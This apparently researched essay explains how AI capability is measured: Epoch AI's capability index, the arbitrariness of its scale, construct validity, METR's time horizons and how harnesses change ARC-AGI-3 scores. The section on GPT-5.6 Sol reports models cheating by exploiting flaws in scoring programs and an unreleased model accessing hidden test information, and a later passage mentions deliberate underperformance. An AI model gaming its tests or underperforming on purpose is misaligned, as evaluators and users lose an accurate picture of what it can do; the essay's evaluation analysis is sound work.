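The slope describes how sharply a benchmark separates models near its difficulty. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but a model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* attributes this to a trade-off in how much the difficulty of the questions varies. If they are all about equally hard, the benchmark detects small differences within a narrow range.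 If their difficulty varies widely, it covers a wider range but has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

The formula also lets researchers compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 20 points above that difficulty, and 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 10 points below. The two benchmarks are therefore 30 points apart in difficulty, and the new model is 40 points above the old one in capability.

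The comparison depends entirely on the third model. If leaked answers had raised its score on the hard benchmark from 12% to 27%, the true gap between the benchmarks would be 40 points, and the new model's lead would be 50 points instead of 40.

Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving about four fifths of the possible combinations missing. From those scores they estimated 253 numbers, or about one for every five scores. They suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still scored near the bottom of the curve, where it is almost flat.

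The current version of the index also gives a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% reveals little about how far the model's capability is from the benchmark's difficulty.

### What the scores leave open

As with chess ratings, the formula uses only differences, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81. On the published index, Epoch AI sets GPT-5 to 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130.

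As a result, percentage comparisons of index scores are meaningless. GPT-5 scores 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the first scale and 15% higher on the second. Ratios between differences stay the same when the zero and unit change, just as a rise of 20 degrees Celsius is still twice a rise of 10 when both are converted to Fahrenheit. A claim that progress has accelerated compares differences, so it appears not to depend on the choice of scale.

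But the scores also leave open whether equal differences are equal gains. Define a new scale on which capability doubles for every 10 points of the old one:

X = 2^((C − 130) / 10)

If Y is a benchmark's difficulty converted in the same way, the expected score becomes X^k / (X^k + Y^k), where k is 10 × slope / ln 2. This formula predicts the same score as the original formula for every model on every benchmark. Suppose the best model gains 10 points a year, and we follow its results on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 145.

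| Year | Old scale (C) | New scale (X) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 | 18% |
| 1 | 140 | 2 | 38% |
| 2 | 150 | 4 | 62% |
| 3 | 160 | 8 | 82% |

Progress is steady on the old scale but accelerates on the new one, and no benchmark result could show which scale is right. To call the progress steady is to assume that going from 150 to 160 is as large an improvement as going from 130 to 140.

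The choice of curve has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted withheld scores about as well as the logistic curve. Going from 73% to 88% and going from 88% to 95% are equal gains in capability on the logistic curve, but on the straight line the first gain is about twice as large as the second. Using many benchmarks reduces this problem, because a model that scores near the top of one benchmark often scores near the middle of a harder one, where the two curves are much more alike.

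### Has progress accelerated?

The following values come from the data that Epoch AI used for an analysis of the trend on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
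| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in these data, but its lead over GPT-5.5 Pro was much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. GPT-4.5 scored almost nine points higher than the first version of GPT-4o, although voters mostly preferred an older model's jokes and poems to GPT-4.5's.

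Since reasoning models first appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, used the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, and in the best fit the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024.

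An increase in the rate fits these data better than a constant rate, but the size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI reports a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of two lines over one, so someone who initially thought both equally likely should now give two lines a probability of about 85%. That calculation leaves out every other shape, including a smooth curve.

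Ho and colleagues found a change in the same month, with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of the twofold threshold they had set. When they tested their method on simulated data that contained no acceleration, it gave a false positive 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would therefore multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6.

The date is puzzling because its 90% interval ends in August 2024, a month before the first reasoning models came out. A sudden jump in scores may explain this. On Epoch AI's later trend lines, a leading reasoning model in September 2024 would score about 137 and a leading non-reasoning model about 133. The line for reasoning models is steeper and, extended backwards, meets the other in February 2024. Two connected lines cannot represent a jump, so fitting them to these scores would put the change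 of pace too early.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends of several shapes to four measures of progress. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them: the ECI, a mathematics index and METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A separate line for reasoning models fit these three measures best, though several smooth curves also fit well. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for WeirdML's restrictive conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

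The agreement between the other three measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they cover many of the same models and mostly test programming and mathematics. Companies have trained models heavily on such tasks, partly because a computer can check the answers. Progress may have sped up much more on these tasks than on others.

The choice of benchmarks could also have exaggerated the change. Suppose the index is a weighted average, and models improve by 20 points a year in mathematics and programming and by 8 in everything else. If the two groups count equally, the index rises by 14 points a year. If mathematics and programming count for three quarters, it rises by 17 for the same models. Benchmark makers tend to write tests that the best current models find hard but not impossible, so the mix of benchmarks changes as models improve.

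Ho and colleagues found that randomly removing benchmarks made little difference to their estimate of the overall rate of progress. But random removal mostly preserves the mix of subjects, so it can't show whether the mix is biased. They acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

They also looked for signs that companies had trained models to do well on particular tests. Models' estimated capabilities were higher on benchmarks that AI companies had publicly reported than on others, by about two and a half months of progress. A difference that small could be due to chance. The comparison would also miss any training that raised scores on both groups of benchmarks without making the models more useful.

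### Does capability have a natural scale?

The psychologist Joel Michell has long criticised his field for assuming that mental abilities are quantities without testing whether they are. The same objection applies to AI. If one pupil gets six sums right out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but few people would conclude she is 50% better. Similarly, a benchmark can rank models without showing how far apart their abilities are.

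Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. For example, it says that when it launched the ECI, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If this held throughout and a model at 130 could do 15-minute tasks, models at 140, 150 and 160 could do tasks of 1, 4 and 16 hours. The first 10-point gain would add 45 minutes and the last would add 12 hours, so whether the gains are equal depends on whether one cares about doublings or hours.

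One reply to Michell's objection is that equal steps on the index have a definite meaning. On any one benchmark, if the formula is right, each additional 10 points multiplies the ratio of correct to incorrect answers by the same factor. But steps that are equal in this sense may not be equal improvements in doing research or giving legal advice.

Another reply is that some conclusions do not depend on the scale. Any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher leaves the order of the models unchanged. A sudden change of pace is also fairly robust, because a smooth rescaling multiplies the score gains just before and just after the change by almost the same factor. It can bend a straight line into a curve but cannot create a sharp corner. A clearly visible corner would therefore support Epoch AI's claim, but with so few record-setting models, a corner is hard to tell from a gradual curve.

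Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm, so a mercury and an alcohol thermometer that matched at two fixed points could give different readings in between. Thermodynamics eventually provided a scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid. This gives some hope for a better measure of AI capability, but nobody yet has a comparable theory to base it on.

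### Construct validity

A better scale would still be of little use if the tests lacked construct validity, meaning that they didn't measure what they were meant to measure. Someone who wants help with a tax return cares whether a model can do the calculations, and a mathematics benchmark matters only as evidence of that.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed this idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They were concerned with properties such as anxiety, which have no accepted direct measure to check a test against. They proposed stating what a theory of the property predicts and seeing whether the test results agree. For example, anxiety scores should rise before an operation and fall after successful treatment. If they don't, either the test or the theory is wrong, and further evidence has to show which. Similarly, if a mathematics benchmark measures mathematical ability,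 changing the names in a question should make little difference to a model's score.

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added two more specific requirements in 1959: different tests of the same property should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). For example, a multiple-choice mathematics test and a proof-writing test should rank models similarly, and both should agree less with a test of recognising places in photographs. If the multiple-choice mathematics test agrees best with multiple-choice tests in law and history, it may mostly measure skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

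Discriminant validity is hard to establish for AI models because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Two tests can then correlate strongly because both reflect size. If r is the correlation between the tests, and a and b are their correlations with size, the correlation that remains among models of equal size is:

remaining correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.85 with each other and each correlates at 0.9 with size. After controlling for size, the correlation between the tests is only 0.21, so they have much less in common apart from size than the 0.85 suggests.

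Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a problem of this kind in real data from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The data were the models' results on parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. Kearns compared three ways of estimating capabilities from these results.

Latent factor models, which psychologists developed to study people, estimate a few hidden variables that would explain why scores rise and fall together. They don't account for the size of an AI model, and the dominant factor they found appeared to be a proxy for it. Observational scaling laws, which come from computer science, reduce the scores to a few numbers that are used to predict results on other tasks. The main number tracked size too. These laws also don't account for measurement error, so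 they fit accidental features of the tests they were built on.

Kearns's own method assumes that size influences capabilities, which influence scores, with some error in each score. It removed the dominant factor that resembled size and fitted the data better than the factor model on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity. It also predicted results on unfamiliar tests more accurately than the scaling-law model. This last result is the best evidence for the method, because a flexible model can fit the scores it was built on without being able to predict new ones.

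The ECI uses a single latent variable and doesn't account for model size, so Kearns's criticism may apply to it too. But the index can't be measuring size alone, because o3-mini scores 141.5, about four points above GPT-4.5, a much larger model. Reasoning training clearly also affects the scores of recent models. Kearns's method would be difficult to apply to these models because the leading companies rarely publish their sizes.

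### One number or several

A single score discards differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two numbers explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was close to general capability. He called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

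Two models with the same average capability can suit different tasks, which can matter a great deal to a user. Suppose one model has a capability of 160 in mathematics and 140 in vision, and another has 150 in both. On a mathematics task with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the first has a 73% chance of success and the second 50%. If the task also requires reading a diagram, with the same difficulty and slope, and the two steps succeed independently, the first model's chance falls to 20% and the second's to 25%.

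Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which partly address this problem. But they group tests by subject, and two mathematics problems may require quite different abilities.

Burden and colleagues estimated the navigation and vision of simulated agents separately, starting from what each task demands. Lexin Zhou and colleagues extended this approach to language models in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in Nature in 2026. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as quantitative reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences, and had a language model rate questions from 63 tasks on every scale. They tested 15 models and estimated each model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

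The researchers used these ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. Their predictions were better than those of strong systems that worked directly from the question's text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, put the accuracy at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. How good that is depends on how often the models succeed. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, always predicting success will be right 80% of the time.

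A profile of eighteen numbers requires more data than a single index, and errors by the model that rates the questions affect the estimated abilities. The scales also cover only the demands that someone thought to include. A single index can use old benchmarks for which only the overall score is available, which helps in tracking progress over several years. It also fits the existing scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues' formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

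### A cause of the scores or a summary of them?

The formula treats capability as the cause of the scores, but a number can fit the data well without standing for any single thing inside the models. General capability might be like body temperature, which causes the readings of several thermometers, so they all rise when it does. Or it might be like socioeconomic status, which sociologists often calculate from income, education and occupation. Someone who loses their job has a lower status as a result, but we wouldn't say the lower status caused the job loss.

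In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), the psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden examined this question for human abilities. They argued that the usual statistical models make sense only if the latent variable exists and causes the scores. Otherwise there is no reason to expect one number to explain why different tests agree. In a later paper they applied the same two conditions to validity, so a test of something that doesn't exist can't be valid, however well it predicts other results.

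They also warned that a variable can explain differences between people without describing anything within a single person. People differ in height largely because of their genes, but no one grows taller from week to week because their genes change. Similarly, one number might explain most of the differences among 179 AI models even if no model contained a single general ability. The models differ in data, computing power and training methods, which companies often improve together.

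An AI model's benchmark scores could also rise together because its abilities help each other develop. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that human abilities could become correlated this way, as when better reading helps a child learn mathematics. Skill at programming might likewise help a model learn logical reasoning. The index would then be more than a summary of the scores, even though no general ability caused them to rise together.

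A high correlation between benchmarks is consistent with all three accounts, but experiments could help distinguish the accounts. Researchers can copy an AI model and train each copy differently, which they can't do with people. For example, they could train one copy only on mathematics.

| Account | Expected result of training only on mathematics |
|---|---|
| A general ability causes the scores | If mathematics improves through that ability, the other scores rise too, by amounts that match the benchmarks' slopes |
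| The index summarises separate skills | Mathematics scores rise and the rest barely change |
| Skills help each other develop | Mathematics scores rise first, and related skills then become easier to learn |

A rise in mathematics alone would not completely rule out a general ability, because the training might have added only a narrow skill. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several subjects and kinds of training. The formula also predicts that once a model's general capability is known, its result on one programming benchmark should tell us nothing more about its result on another. "Claudiness" counts against this prediction. Claude models tend to be strong in programming but weak in vision, so there must be at least two underlying variables.

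Forecasters can use the index without knowing whether a general ability causes the scores or the index summarises separate skills, provided the relationships between benchmarks stay the same. The answer matters more for inferring how a model will do on work that no benchmark covers. If a general ability causes the scores, a high index is a reason to expect good performance on that work too. If the index summarises separate skills, it is a reason to expect this only where the work requires the skills that the benchmarks tested.

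## METR's time horizon: estimates beyond the longest tasks

The unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index is arbitrary, so a score of 150 means little on its own. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the working time of a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. When the model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than the person would. In 2026, the best models began to succeed on most of METR's longest tasks, and their estimated horizons then depended heavily on assumptions.

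### From working time to a horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no usable times, a researcher or outside expert estimates the length.

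An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that METR fits to each model's results, which is equivalent to:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success. β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve from chess ratings again, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of the opponent's rating. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model should succeed on 60% of one-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it should succeed on 80% of tasks, is only 12 minutes.

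The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon grows

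METR originally estimated that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023 and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024, mostly because of the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The post *METR Time Horizons* converts the recent pace to roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

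The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking account of people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%, because METR's averages leave out anyone who got stuck. METR points to an error in the other direction, since the people it hires don't know the code and take longer than someone who works with it every day.

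An error that grew with task length would change the estimated doubling time. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take most professionals, and progress would be faster than it appears. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may also not always represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and compared this with how long it takes people. Difficulty rose with human time overall but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude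 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about an hour, so much of the growth between them was in the range where difficulty hardly changed. Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling represents the same gain, but they do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the 50% point to locate it. If a model still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond them, and METR has to extrapolate the fitted curve. If the model succeeds on every task, no finite horizon fits best, just as winning every game against a chess opponent gives no finite rating difference.

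The extension depends heavily on β, which depends on how the model does on easy tasks. Suppose three models each succeed on 80% of 8-hour tasks, the longest in the set. METR's formula gives the following horizons.

| Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 80% | 16 hours |
| 97% | 80% | 32 hours |
| 93% | 80% | 88 hours |

The worst of the three models has the longest horizon. Its failures on easy tasks make its curve shallower, so the curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

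METR found the same effect in the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Its estimated 50% horizon was about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, although the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. METR also tried other reasonable curves, which gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

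A few tasks can have a similarly large effect on the estimate. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the change came from five difficult machine-learning tasks. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had never succeeded at one of them, and Opus 4.6 always did. A model that had seen the solutions would produce the same pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the results are legitimate, partly because Opus 4.6 was also good at similar tasks elsewhere.

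The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it put at 8 hours or more. When it compared earlier estimates with actual working times, about four fifths of the estimates were within a factor of four. A task is more likely to be counted among the longest if its estimate is too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR estimated. One rough correction lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

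METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and none was over 30 hours, so the top of the interval is well above the length of any task the model attempted. At a doubling time of four months, going from the bottom of the interval to the top would take about 11 months. METR now warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

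The Mythos result is therefore best read as a lower bound. It is good evidence that the model could do many tasks that take people a working day, but almost no evidence about whether it could do tasks that take a week.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating runs

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated in some runs. Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR published three estimates.

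| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of the three estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of almost 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. With the strictest count, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is slightly shorter than that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. With the most generous count, Sol's horizon is nine times as long as the longest task in the set.

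Suppose that in ten attempts at a task, a model succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the cheating runs are excluded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. To know the model's honest success rate, METR would have to know how the five cheating runs would have gone if the model had followed the rules.

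Counting them as failures assumes that the model would have failed all five without cheating, so it gives a lower bound on the model's honest skill. This makes more sense if the ability being measured is getting legitimate work done without supervision, because a user who asks for a faster program has no use for one that only falsifies its measured time. But the horizon then reflects the model's tendency to cheat as well as its skill. If two models are equally skilled, the one that cheats more will have the shorter horizon, and a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by stopping it from cheating, without improving its skill.

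Leaving out the runs in which a model cheated assumes that it would have done as well in them as in the others. This is doubtful, because a model may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck, and the remaining runs would then be the easier ones. Counting the runs as successes gives an upper bound on honest skill. Finding a flaw in a scoring program is also a skill, and an important one for security, but the task's length doesn't measure it. If a task takes a person 20 hours and the flaw takes ten minutes to find, a model that exploits the flaw hasn't shown that it can do 20 hours of work.

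Evaluators also have to decide which runs involved cheating. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Any cheating they miss counts as success. Evaluators can also penalize legitimate behavior. Metavert describes cases from January 2026 in which agents lost marks for aiming at a stated score threshold, although they had followed their instructions correctly.

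The best remedy is to fix the flaw and run the task again. METR had already changed or removed some tasks in January because they were easy to cheat on. Fixing flaws becomes harder as models get better at finding ones the designers missed. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that repeatedly accessed hidden information that could help it pass METR's tests.

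### Predicting horizons from other benchmarks

METR takes at least a week or two to measure a model and skips some models altogether. In February 2026, a contributor to an online forum tried to predict the horizons of two new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from their results on other benchmarks. The forecaster began with Epoch AI's method of combining benchmarks, added four recent ones, and estimated each model's capability from ten benchmarks in all. The next step was to fit a line to eight models that METR had already measured:

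log(horizon) = a + b × capability

The forecaster gave stronger models more weight when fitting the line, then used it to convert the new models' capabilities into time horizons. The line matched GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well, but both were among the eight models used to fit it, so the match was weak evidence that the line could predict new models' horizons.

The forecaster's Twitter followers had guessed 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 for Codex. The calculation matched their guess for Codex but gave a much higher figure for Opus, mainly because of its score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The forecaster distrusted this result, suspecting that both companies had published the scores that made their models look good, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

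Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with results on many of the same benchmarks. Its very high score on ARC-AGI-2 made that benchmark look easier than before, while SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, now looked harder. Of these two benchmarks, Opus had a score only on ARC-AGI-2 and Codex only on SWE-Bench Pro. When the forecaster repeated the calculation, Codex came out slightly ahead of Opus, although neither had any new scores, and Gemini led with a time horizon of 11 hours. Opus and Codex had only one benchmark in common, on which their scores were 63% and 65%, so the comparison between them depended on how hard the other benchmarks were estimated to be.

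METR later estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and still ranked it first in March, ahead of Codex. The first calculation had therefore put the two in the right order, unlike the one with more data. The forecaster's guess for Opus was more than a quarter too low, but the Twitter guess would have been very close to METR's estimate from private tasks alone, a little over 7 hours. When the measured value is this uncertain, one comparison can't show whether the prediction method works.

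Forecasters have since applied the same idea to newer models. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. Such estimates magnify small errors in the index. If five points correspond to a doubling of the horizon, Claude Fable 5's interval of 159.3 to 165.8 on Epoch AI's index spreads its predicted horizon over a factor of about 2.5. Extending the line past the models that METR has measured adds more uncertainty.

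### What longer tasks can repair

METR has since begun using harder and messier tasks. In September 2026, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen to help judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

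A broader update followed on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results from a new set of tasks, some of which would take people far longer than any in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

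Adding longer tasks directly fixes the extrapolation problem. If a model succeeds on most 20-hour tasks and fails most 100-hour ones, its 50% point lies between them, and its occasional failures on 10-minute tasks affect the estimate much less. The fix may not last long, because at 3.6 months per doubling, a 40-hour horizon would reach 160 hours in just over seven months.

Longer tasks are also harder to time. METR has typically had people make about four attempts at each task it timed. At that rate, thirty 40-hour tasks would require 4,800 hours of skilled work, or about two and a half years for one person. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Adding more tasks will average out random errors in these estimates, but it won't correct a tendency to overestimate or underestimate all long tasks.

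A longer task set also doesn't settle how to count cheating, and can't show that human working time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of AI difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, especially as the tasks get longer. If the plot went flat again between, say, 40 and 200 hours, a model's horizon could rise from 40 to 200 hours with little improvement in the model's ability.

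METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work. Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their staff gave to AI systems. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from capability scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length, because an expert may do in one hour what takes METR's hired professionals up to ten. Even after a full tenfold correction, the extrapolated horizons would be three to four times as long, which suggests that success on tidy tasks overstates success on messier ones.

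METR's new set includes some tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed tests for METR's researchers to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers judged none of the tests useful. Opus 5.5 was still rated "borderline above the bar", whereas every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to show how quickly models are improving at them, and each one requires a person who can tell whether the work is good.

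## Failed tests: when a model can do more than it shows

METR's time horizons became hard to estimate when models passed almost every task. Low scores can mislead too, because a model may fail a test it would pass under other conditions. Testers may have given it too little memory or the wrong tools, or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. Models play through a harness, the software that manages their tools, memory and attempts during a test. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the model's score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

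The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and relies on the model's own notes to carry information from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
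| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort, but this explains almost none of the gap, which is still 36 points when both harnesses use maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

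OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The score measures how efficiently a player uses its moves compared with people, not the share of games it solves. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

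OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the harness greatly affects them. Changing the harness required no further training, so the model could not have learned anything new about puzzles from the change.

The model was part of a larger system when it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, just as it was when it scored 99.9%. If the model is the mathematical function at the core of each system, as Harding and Sharadin propose, both scores describe the same model under different conditions. The 99.9% score is closer to what customers get when they use OpenAI's recommended settings. The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing companies, though identical conditions can still favour a model whose developer trained it to work under those conditions.

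The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers state the settings and the cost. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The distinction is sensible because a score achieved with a harness that contains hints about the games would partly measure the skill of the person who wrote the harness.

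Mixing the two kinds of score exaggerates progress. TNW admits it was among the outlets that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a difference of about 92 points, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the difference was about 55 points.

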